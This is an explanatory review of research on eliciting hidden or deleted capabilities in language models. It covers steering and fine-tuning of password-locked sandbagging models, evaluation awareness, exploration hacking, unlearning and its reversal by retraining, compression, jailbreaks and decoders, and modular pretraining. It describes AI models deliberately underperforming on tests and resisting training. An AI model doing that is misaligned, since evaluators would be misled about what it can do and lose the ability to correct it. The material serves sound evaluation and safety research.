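Fine-tuning changes the weights and needs examples of good answers. Activation steering alters the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights or needing such examples. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out answers to multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked when the model had to write code.

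Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because of the way it was done. The usual method adds a fixed push to the activations. Theirs sets one component of the activations to a particular value:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, and v is a vector of length 1 that points from the average activations when the model underperforms to the average when it answers as well as it can. The product h·v measures how far the activations lie along v. The formula replaces that amount with t, the value recorded when the model was answering well. Le and colleagues call those recordings the honest reference. They make this edit at five layers, which they choose by checking where it brings the model's answers closest to the honest ones.

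In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when the password unlocked it. As the researchers raised the value from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. This explains why weaker edits can fail. Setting the value to 0, less than a third of the way, recovered only about a third of the hidden performance, while setting it to +68 recovered 98%.

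Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It recovered 94% and 99% on two of the locked models that Hofstätter's team released, but only 44% on a third. On code, it worked for three models specialised in programming but recovered only 39% in a general one. So the earlier conclusion about steering no longer holds for multiple-choice questions, and whether it holds for code depends on the model.

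The main obstacle is the need for an honest reference. Two pairs of recordings were enough to recover 97% of the gap in the two models where this was tried, but getting them requires two cases in which the model answers well. In these experiments, the password usually produced those answers. An evaluator who suspects a model of withholding has no password, and a version of the method that didn't use one recovered only about 28% of the gap.

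The recordings can come from a harmless task. A direction taken from grade-school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge, which suggests that the direction marks whether the model is withholding an answer and depends little on the subject. But the recordings have to come from the same kind of sandbagging. When the direction came from models instructed to underperform, it recovered almost none of the gap in password-locked models.

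Both techniques failed on one kind of model, which combined a password lock with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted requests. With the password, its accuracy was within four points of the original model's, so it had the ability. Without the password, the activation edit recovered nothing, and the fine-tuning that Le and colleagues tried recovered at most 19% of the gap. An evaluator relying on either result would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

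The researchers could easily have missed this if they had looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. By that measure, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap on a released model of the same type. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and in coherent answers the edit recovered 35% of the gap.

### Revealed or taught

Suppose a model fails a test, then passes after training on examples. The training may have revealed an ability already in the weights, or it may have taught the model something new. Both cases can produce the same pair of test scores before and after training.

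Prompts, like fine-tuning, can supply an ability the model lacked. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and exclude prompts that supply the ability themselves. Under this definition, a prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. With fine-tuning, it is harder to tell whether the examples bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one.

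One approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A pure guess among four options costs 2 bits, while an answer that the model is 93% sure of costs about 0.1. The excess description length, or EDL, of a training run on n examples is

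EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − nL

where cᵢ is the cost of the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average cost of answers to new questions once training is over. It adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end.

Two invented models both start by guessing on four-option questions, at 2 bits per answer, and both train on 1,000 of them, ending at 0.1 bits per answer. The first reaches 0.1 bits after a single example. Its answers take 2 + 999 × 0.1 = 101.9 bits in total, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole run, so its answers take about 1,050 bits and its EDL is about 950 bits. The subject matter of 1,000 questions can't fit into 2 bits, so the first model must have had most of it already. The second may well have learned it from the examples.

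It can seem strange that one example achieves so much. Donoway and colleagues explain it by supposing that the model has several rules available and doesn't know which one the user wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4", or "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". One example settles the matter, and the model can then add any numbers it likes, because it could add all along. (Their formal version of this has a slip: its two conditions can both hold only if there are exactly as many rules as possible labels. The idea doesn't depend on it.)

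Teaching a model a new capability tends to look different from drawing out one it is withholding. Suppose a task has 50 separate parts and each training example covers one of them at random. A model that has to see every part will need about 225 examples on average, and its score on the whole task will stay low until it has seen most of the parts.

Experiments support this picture. *Bits That Count* found that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, across tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Its controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained weights instead of bits, and found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the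 improvement that full fine-tuning gives. A hundred weights take up a few hundred bytes, which is far too little to hold the contents of a chemistry course.

Still, if a model does well after only a few examples, that doesn't prove it already had the ability. In the auditing game, most models scored nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the moves in the demonstration. The demonstration taught them a winning method simple enough to learn from one example. Models can also learn an answer format from a few examples. Donoway and colleagues advise testers to score only the answer itself, since otherwise a model that has merely learned to write "The answer is" will seem to have learned something important.

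Needing many training examples to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the training taught it. Greenblatt's locked models needed a few hundred multiple-choice questions to regain an ability they were known to have. Each answer carries at most 2 bits of information, so it is better to count bits than examples.

Oak's improvement after training may reflect both ability it was withholding and something new it learned. Its capture-the-flag score rose by 13 points when it was given the password and by about 35 after training on one demonstration. The demonstration may have added the other 22 or so points by teaching Oak something about using the tools, or the password may not bring out everything that Oak can do.

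Transfer between tasks is better evidence that the model already had the capability. Cedar improved at capture-the-flag exercises after training on a science question, which doesn't teach hacking. The activation edit provides similar evidence. It writes the same five numbers into the network for every question, which is too few to hold the answers, and edits in random directions recovered almost nothing.

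Testers can also give the same training to a model that they know lacks the ability. If it improves as much as the suspect does, the training probably taught both of them. This is a sensible check, but it needs a well-matched model. A smaller one may gain less because it learns more slowly, and a model of equal size may have the same hidden ability. (Developers who try to delete knowledge from a model meet the same difficulty when further training brings the knowledge back.)

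Whether training reveals a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one matters less once outsiders have the weights, because they can supply the training examples themselves. The difference matters more for a model that stays behind a company's interface or might act by itself.

### When the model can recognise a test

Password-locked models stand in for a kind of model that worries evaluators more, one that underperforms because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models already have many of the abilities sandbagging would require: they can detect signs of an evaluation, behave differently when they do, and imitate a less capable system. In artificial scenarios, some have schemed to achieve a goal.

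Even so, a given low score may not be the result of sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected unless somebody had trained them to, because they would have to work out when and how to underperform, and that reasoning might show in the text they write before answering. They say they can't offer strong assurances of this.

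Le and colleagues tried their method on a small model that reacts to signs of evaluation instead of a password. It answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary prompts and 4% when the prompt indicated a test, even in new wording. The activation edit recovered 99% of the difference. In a variant with longer written answers, however, they found no edit that worked and kept the text fluent for three of the four models they tried. The sandbagging did not arise by itself in either experiment.

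A model that recognises training could also undermine it by performing well on the training examples, which leaves nothing to correct, while still underperforming elsewhere. Reward-based training also has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer. This happened by accident with Greenblatt's locked models in mathematics. A model could also withhold good answers strategically, which researchers call exploration hacking. In April 2026, researchers reported that they had trained models to resist reward-based elicitation.

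Training on demonstrations doesn't require the model to first produce something worth rewarding, but evaluators can't always get suitable demonstrations. Training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts may disrupt its own way of reasoning, and for open-ended research there may be no example answer to copy. If nobody can reliably judge the results either, evaluators can't use rewards. They can then only train on tasks that people can check and hope that the effect carries over. The blue team tried this with Oak.

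## Testing whether a deleted capability is gone

Greenblatt's team could always check a locked model with its password, so they knew it still had the ability. Developers who try to delete knowledge from a model have no such password. If the model once had the knowledge but now fails a test for it, either the deletion worked or the knowledge has only become harder to reach. Testing the model at other access points can help to tell which.

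### How unlearning works

A company may want a finished model to forget somebody's private data, a copyrighted book or biology that could help someone make a weapon. The sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without the material, but that costs too much for a large model. A company that plans ahead can filter the training data or confine the material to a removable part of the network. Unlearning instead trains the finished model further to try to make it forget the material.

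The developer collects a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which stands for everything the model should keep. In many methods, training then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

L_forget shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, L_retain shrinks as it gets better at the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set and leaves out L_retain. Afterwards the developer tests the model on both sets, hoping for a low score on the forget set and an unchanged score on the retain set.

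### One unlearned model at several access points

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a small open model, forget a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. They did this in 100 successive rounds, each simulating a new removal request. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried five ways to restore it.

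They also measured how far the activations had moved. At each layer of the network, they took the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most and recorded the average position of the activations along them. The distance between an altered model and the original is

distance = (1/L) Σ ‖pᵢ(altered) − pᵢ(original)‖

where pᵢ is the position at layer i and L is the number of layers.

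| Yi-6B | Accuracy on the forget set | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.90% | 0 |
| After unlearning | 0.00% | 31.66 |
| Compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.00% | 32.21 |
| Given five examples from the forget set | 0.01% | 30.83 |
| Given reworded prompts | 0.03% | 29.14 |
| Given a standard jailbreak text | 0.03% | 30.04 |
| Briefly retrained on the forget set | 78.21% | 1.04 |

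The two columns show the same pattern. Compression and the three kinds of prompt left the accuracy at practically zero and the activations about as far from the original as before, while retraining restored both. A tester who could send the model text but not retrain it would have tried three different kinds of prompt, seen no score above 0.03%, and reported that the knowledge was gone.

This was an extreme case, because the unlearning had wrecked the model. Even at a slightly gentler setting, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the score on grade-school maths problems from 39.6% to zero. Prompting can't achieve much with a model that has stopped working, and Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion about prompts and compression to collapses of this kind.

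But the collapse also produced a clear false negative. When the researchers retrained the gentler version on the forgotten abstracts and code, its maths score rose from zero to 39.9%. Abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught it school maths from nothing, so most of the skill was probably still in the weights when it scored zero.

Some models did not regain the deleted capability when retrained. After deletion with training steps ten times as large as in the mildest setting, retraining raised accuracy on the forget set only to 2.1%. The activations could have predicted this, since their distance from the original was 133 before retraining, compared with about 12 in the mildest setting. However, the distance at which recovery fails differs between models. Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 31.66, while a version of Llama-3-8B at 33.85 stayed at 0.2% after retraining.

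### Recovered or taught again

The maths result doesn't show what happened to the forgotten texts, because the researchers retrained the model on those same texts. The retraining clearly taught the model something, since with a different unlearning method the retrained model scored 83.8% on the forget set, nearly five points above the original model.

Xu and colleagues therefore also tried other material. With a tenth as much text as the forget set contains, text from the forget set itself brought accuracy to 67.3%, while text from the retain set or unrelated sources restored almost none of the lost accuracy. With as much text as the whole forget set, retain-set text brought accuracy to 75.9% and unrelated text brought it to 65.7%. A tester who tried only the smaller amount of retain-set or unrelated text would again have wrongly concluded that the capability was gone.

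Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, but part of the 65.7% may not come from remembering them. If the score counts correctly predicted words, which seems likely for this kind of material, any working language model would get many of them right. Yi-6B itself scores 65.5% on the retain set. The score should be compared with that of a Yi-6B that never saw the forgotten texts, but training one is too expensive.

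Researchers get round this by inventing the facts. A benchmark called TOFU contains questions about 200 authors who do not exist. A model can learn about them only from the researchers, so it is cheap to make one copy that has seen the facts and another that has not. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used TOFU to check the tests themselves. They gave unlearned models and models that had never seen the facts the same retraining on the forget set, and compared how much each gained:

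R = min(gain of the model that never saw the facts / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

An R of 1 suggests that the unlearned model learned the capability anew. An R of 0.5 means that the unlearned model gained twice as much, which suggests that it had kept some of the capability.

For compression, they compared each score before and after, so a value of 1 means that compression did not raise the score. The printed formula has the two scores the wrong way round, and would give a better rating to a measure whose score rose after compression. They also checked whether each measure could distinguish 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not. The table gives five of their twelve measures.

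| What the measure records | Telling the two groups apart (AUC) | Steadiness under compression | R under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readily the model completes an answer from its opening | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap between the model's answer and the right one | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the right answer, reworded | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
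| Signs that a text was in the training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

When scored on the text they wrote, unlearned models picked up the facts about twice as fast as models that had never seen them. They were no faster when scored on the probability they assigned to a reworded answer, but this result deserves less weight because that measure is the worst of the five at identifying which models have learned the facts. Most of the evidence in the table suggests that unlearning left something behind.

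Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, which would have ruled out the badly damaged Yi-6B. Their result covers the roughly 400 models that remained, all small copies of Llama 3.2 tested on their knowledge of invented authors.

### Why compression sometimes brings knowledge back

People often compress open models to run them on cheaper hardware, so compression is an access point that users can reach without trying to recover a deleted capability. Compression did not restore the deleted capability in Yi-6B, but Xu's and Dorna's teams both cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which compression alone reversed apparently successful unlearning.

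Rounding can explain the difference. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so compression moves each weight to the nearest one available. Suppose the available values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.031 to 0.033. Both numbers round to 0.03, so compression erases the change. If unlearning had moved the weight to 0.047, it would round to 0.05 and the change would survive. (Some small changes also survive, because they happen to cross a boundary between two values.)

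The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers have a reason to keep it low during unlearning, since large steps damage the abilities they want to keep. The most careful unlearning may therefore be the easiest for compression to reverse. Yi-6B went through 100 rounds of unlearning, and the changes to its weights had evidently added up. Xu and colleagues did not report the size of those changes, but the model's activations had shifted substantially, and compression did not reverse the shift.

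The result also depends on the measure. In Dorna's table, compression hardly affects the measures based on what the model writes. It has a much larger effect on the probability of the right answer, where a steadiness of 0.60 corresponds to a rise of about two thirds. A right answer whose probability rises from 3% to 5% is still less likely than a wrong one at 40%, so the text stays the same. Two researchers testing the same model could therefore disagree about whether compression restored knowledge.

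### Facts that a decoder can read

The activations may hold a fact that neither compression nor a prompt brings into the text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain how this could happen in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* A language model's last layer turns the activations into one score for each possible next word, and only the differences between scores affect the choice of word. If the activations record a fact along a direction that adds the same amount to every score, the fact is in the network but does not affect the output.

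They put this as two bounds on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

S is the fact, R is the activations, Z is the next word, and C is the text so far. The signal μ is the part of the activations that depends on the fact. N(μ) and Var(μ) measure how much the signal varies, and τ² is the variance of the noise around it. The last layer affects the result only through ε, which measures how unequally that layer treats different words along the signal's direction. When ε is zero, the next word carries no information about the fact, even if the activations carry a lot.

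The theorem assumes that the activations contain noise independent of the text so far, but in its own setup that text completely determines the activations, so there can be no such noise. The point about the last layer is simple algebra and still holds. It shows that a model can hide a fact in this way, but experiments are needed to show whether unlearned models do.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer to read that layer's activations and write an answer in words. One question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned by three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders three layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

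The same pattern held for TOFU's invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. In the biology test, the method that looked best depended on the type of question. After RMU, a method that scrambles the activations the forget set produces, the model scored 31.2% on multiple choice, compared with more than 41% after two other methods. An earlier test of RMU with simple linear probes had also found little remaining knowledge. Yet the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. A model can fail at multiple choice just by ranking a few options badly, and it may still hold enough information for a decoder to write out the answer.

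The decoder, like any probe, may have supplied part of the answer. The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the rest. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions about each of 20 authors, so each decoder had probably trained on many questions about the same authors it was tested on. It could have learned from one question that an author was Chilean and used that to answer another. Training a decoder in the same way on a model that was never trained on the facts would show how much this helps, but the study did not include this comparison.

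Dorna's team also tried probes, on TOFU and a model of the same size. The probed models did very badly on every measure, with no clear trend. The team's probes and Reisizadeh's decoders may differ in quality, but the evidence from hidden activations is less settled than the evidence from retraining.

Reisizadeh's team also propose an unlearning method, PARS, that trains the model and the decoders against each other so that the decoders can recover less information from the model. They claim perfect forgetting on TOFU, but their table shows that the unlearned model still gives 13.0% of the right answers, compared with 26.7% before.

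### Whether one test predicts another

Nobody can try every prompt, so it would help if a quick test on the weights could replace trying the rest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 unlearned models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of these, 64 were checkpoints from eight unlearning methods, eight per method, and the other was a public release.

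Each model had unlearned biology that could help someone cause harm. The researchers tried to recover it with five kinds of test that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. They scored the results on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the best checkpoint from each method, with a separate score for how well the model still writes.

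| Unlearning method | Before any attempt | After the best prompt test | After the best weight or activation test | Writing, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
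| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

These models were in much better condition than Yi-6B, and six of the eight still wrote fairly well. Prompts recovered 14 points under ELM, which trains a model to write as though it lacked the knowledge, but only one or two points under several other methods. Dorna's team cite another study in which rewording the questions raised some scores tenfold. So a tester who found that prompts recover nothing under one method couldn't assume the same of another.

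Changing the weights or activations recovered far more. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning brought back over 25 points, which is too little training to teach much biology. TAR, designed to withstand retraining, gave up only eight points, but it had nearly destroyed the model's ability to write. (The paper's summary says that 16 steps of fine-tuning undo unlearning. Its list of settings includes runs of up to 50.)

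For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt test. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt-based test from the UK's AI Security Institute that the researchers running the other tests could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. In practice, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but this is not guaranteed. For example, on the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt reached 75% and the best change to the weights or activations reached 71%.

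Fine-tuning can set an upper bound on how much prompts recover without predicting which method resists prompts better. Fine-tuning recovered 40 points under representation rerouting and 31 under RMU. By that measure, RMU was more resistant, but prompts recovered only 2 points under representation rerouting and 8 under RMU.

Milder changes predicted the prompt results better. Removing the least important weights, fine-tuning on unrelated text and altering the activations all tended to recover more from models that were also more vulnerable to prompts. Results from the first two also correlated with those from the institute's test, though less strongly. The five prompt tests correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so a tester who has run one or two of them learns rather little from the others.

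To see what tests on the weights and activations add, the researchers used four other test results to predict each model's worst result under prompts. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when they used only prompt tests and 0.83 when they could also choose tests that change the model. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain. Most of the 65 models are stages of the same eight training runs on the same small model, so they are not 65 independent cases.

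The predictions carried over poorly to the institute's own set of biology questions. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on WMDP-Bio, and once the researchers controlled for that correlation, most of the weight and activation tests did little to predict a model's score on the institute's set. Recovering knowledge on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what else the model has kept.

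Reisizadeh's results on TOFU allow a second check, with different methods and a smaller model. Lower numbers in the table mean the test recovered less.

| Method | One answer | Any of 64 answers | One answer after retraining | Overlap with the right answer under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.7% | 84.3% | – | 0.306 |
| PARS | 13.0% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 0.198 |
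| SimNPO | 15.6% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 0.237 |
| RMU | 17.4% | 96.7% | 26.4% | 0.241 |
| NPO | 18.6% | 75.9% | 20.4% | 0.219 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4% | 80.5% | 31.9% | 0.260 |

Here, retraining and adversarial prompts rank the methods in the same order, apart from a tie. The standard test, which takes one answer per question, is a worse guide. It ranks NPO below both SimNPO and RMU, although NPO holds up better than either in all three of the other tests.

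The rankings agreed less closely on the news articles. PARS leaked the least under both retraining and adversarial prompts, but SimNPO ranked last when the retrained models had to reproduce articles and third of six under adversarial prompts. Neither result is strong evidence, because with only five or six methods, swapping two of them in one ranking substantially changes how closely the rankings agree.

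Sampling 64 answers brought most of the scores close to the original model's, as one would expect if unlearning had mainly made the right answers rarer. But the RMU model scored 96.7%, well above the original. Unlearning can't have taught it more about the invented authors, so some of its answers must have passed without containing real knowledge, and the same may be true of the other models.

For a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, failure to restore a deleted capability by fine-tuning is fairly good evidence that prompts won't restore it either, provided the model still works. If fine-tuning does restore the capability, prompts may or may not be able to, as representation rerouting shows. When a model's weights are public, users can also alter the model, so prompt tests cover only part of what they can try. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts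 of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both released with open weights, don't report any tests that altered the models.

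## Capabilities held in separate parts of a network

A developer can decide before training which part of a network will learn a sensitive subject, and later switch that part off for most users. Unlearning, by contrast, starts after the model has learned the material. With separate parts, the developer can use one set of weights to give a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and give everyone else a version without it. An evaluator who tests the version without virology learns almost nothing about the laboratory's version.

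### A layer with switches

Language models process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons, known as an MLP, that transforms the activations passing through it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The combined output is

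h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of activations entering the blocks. E₁ is the large block, part of the network's shared core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch, either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and m₁ is always 1.

The switches would do little if the model's knowledge of virology were spread across the whole network. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions, and applies those changes to all the weights. With gradient routing, the software changes only certain weights, depending on how the developer has labelled the text.

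On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The software always updates the module, but updates the core only with a set probability, one half in the main experiment. On a batch of general text, it always updates the core. One time in five, it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core works whichever modules are on later. The software does not update modules that are off during a batch.

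Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes a simpler version in which only the module learns from sensitive text. In the main experiment, the core also learned from about half of that text, so it picked up some virology by design.

The developer removes a subject by setting its module's switch to 0 or deleting the module. In a small experiment with children's stories, the researchers gave a model an opening in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. The model wrote that he finds a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien stories was on, and that he sees tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

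Many large models already have separate parts, in a design called a mixture of experts. A learned router sends each word fragment to a few of many blocks, called experts. The router learns whatever division of work improves the model's predictions, so the experts need not match subjects that a person would recognise. Roland and colleagues cite earlier research that found learned routing does not reliably separate subjects. Deleting one expert might therefore slightly weaken many abilities without removing any.

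### How much is left when a module is off

Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size, the baseline, on all the text and record its loss on each subject as training goes on. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word fragment, so lower is better.) Then they find the point in the baseline's training at which it had the same loss as the model under test:

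compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

where s(ℓ) is the training step at which the baseline reached loss ℓ. To calculate s, they fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's losses and solve it for s.

A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained baseline does. In the story experiment, the GRAM model had a ratio of 0.61 on the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" when the module for those stories was off. The baseline had the same loss 61% of the way through its training. The ratio for a "removed" subject can therefore be well above zero.

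Most of that 0.61 probably comes from what the other stories teach, such as vocabulary, grammar and how a plot usually goes, rather than from a leak from the module. A separate model trained without any deadline stories scored 0.65. On stories about bygone eras, the GRAM model scored 0.90 with the module off, and the model trained without those stories scored 0.92. The rest of the training text evidently teaches most of what a model needs to predict those stories, which leaves little for a module to hold.

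The ratio can also make the damage seem larger than it is. A model improves quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last 39% of training may not reduce the loss by much. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a model with a ratio of 0.61 would have a loss only 5% above the baseline's.

Developers can remove more of a subject by updating the core less often on sensitive text, but this also weakens the model on the subjects they keep. When the core never learned from the four sensitive story categories, the average ratio was 0.69 on removed categories and 0.88 on kept ones. When the core always learned from them, the averages were 0.89 and 1.04.

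### Four specialist subjects in one model

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The table gives the compute ratios Roland and colleagues report for two settings of the switches.

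| Subject | Only the virology module on | All four modules on |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 |
| Lisp code | 0.070 | 0.843 |

Both columns show results from the same weights. In the first configuration, the model predicts Lisp only as well as the baseline did after 7% of its training. Someone who tested only that configuration would miss an ability that appears as soon as the developer changes the switches.

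A tester who gets past Claude Fable's filters can use the capability they block. But when a module is off, the network doesn't use the module's weights, so a tester can't reach any capability stored in them by changing the prompt, taking more samples or using probes.

A developer can switch four modules on or off in 16 combinations, and can also turn a module up gradually. As the researchers raised the multiplier on the virology module's output from 0 to 1, the ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed level. An evaluator therefore needs to know the exact settings used in the test and those that each group of users will get.

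Testing with every module on is a sensible start, but it may not show what every other configuration can do. The ratio on general text was slightly lower with all four modules on than with one. The error ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a configuration with fewer modules on could be slightly better at some general skill.

The restricted configuration also needs its own test. Cybersecurity still had a ratio of 0.76 with its module off, presumably because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict security papers from web text, ordinary code and general papers. The researchers acknowledge that some sensitive abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them.

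The switches only restrict people who cannot change them. Someone who steals the full set of weights also gets the modules and can turn them on. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights publicly.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured only how well models predict text. Nobody tested whether a model with its cybersecurity module off would fail to write an exploit, or whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation.

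### Retraining a model with a module missing

Removing the module for a subject doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network has no knowledge of it. To check, the researchers retrained each model on 512 sequences about that subject (roughly 0.5 million tokens) for up to 200 passes and kept the best result.

GRAM was compared with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model for each configuration, leaving the unwanted text out of the training data. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the developer trains on each subject after training the main network only on general text. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible. The ratios in the table are averages over five configurations of the 800-million-weight models.

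| Method | General text | Subjects left on | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Before retraining, MaxEnt seemed to have removed the most, although its results varied a lot between runs. After retraining, it had by far the highest ratio on the subjects it was meant to remove.

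The filtered models had never trained on the removed subjects, so their gain of 0.048 shows roughly how much a model can learn from the retraining text. MaxEnt gained 0.447, so most of its improvement probably came from knowledge that had stayed in the weights. GRAM gained 0.087, which is much closer to the filtered models' gain but still almost twice as large, perhaps because the core had learned from some of the sensitive text.

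Roland and colleagues describe half a million tokens as the budget of a limited adversary and expect substantially more text or computing power to restore part of the ability, even in a filtered model.

They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The next table gives the average ratio for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp with only the virology module on. The last column compares the amount of retraining text with the amount of original training text on each subject.

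| Weights | GRAM, subjects removed | GRAM, after retraining | Filtering, after retraining | Retraining text as a share of the subject's original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.704 | 1.089 | 1.051 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.567 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.494 | 0.613 | 0.579 | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.474 | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.2% |

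(The Roland and colleagues website describes this as a trend on virology, but virology was switched on in these runs. The two largest sizes had only one run each.)

Removal seems to become more thorough as models grow, and retraining recovers less. However, the retraining text stayed at 512 sequences while the original training data grew about a hundredfold. Those sequences were enough to teach the smallest models the subject from scratch, since even the filtered model ended up above the baseline. An attacker who collected more text for a larger model might recover much more than the last rows show.

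The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are better at everything. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger restricted models are better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that larger restricted models are less dangerous.

These results also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text, filtered models had a ratio of 0.851 on the removed subjects, because the filter treated unlabelled virology papers as general text. GRAM's ratio was 0.600. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text, and modules that already specialised in a subject seem to have absorbed much of the text's information about it. Retraining raised GRAM's ratio to 0.760, still below that of the filtered models.

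### Models that never trained on the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering with much longer retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

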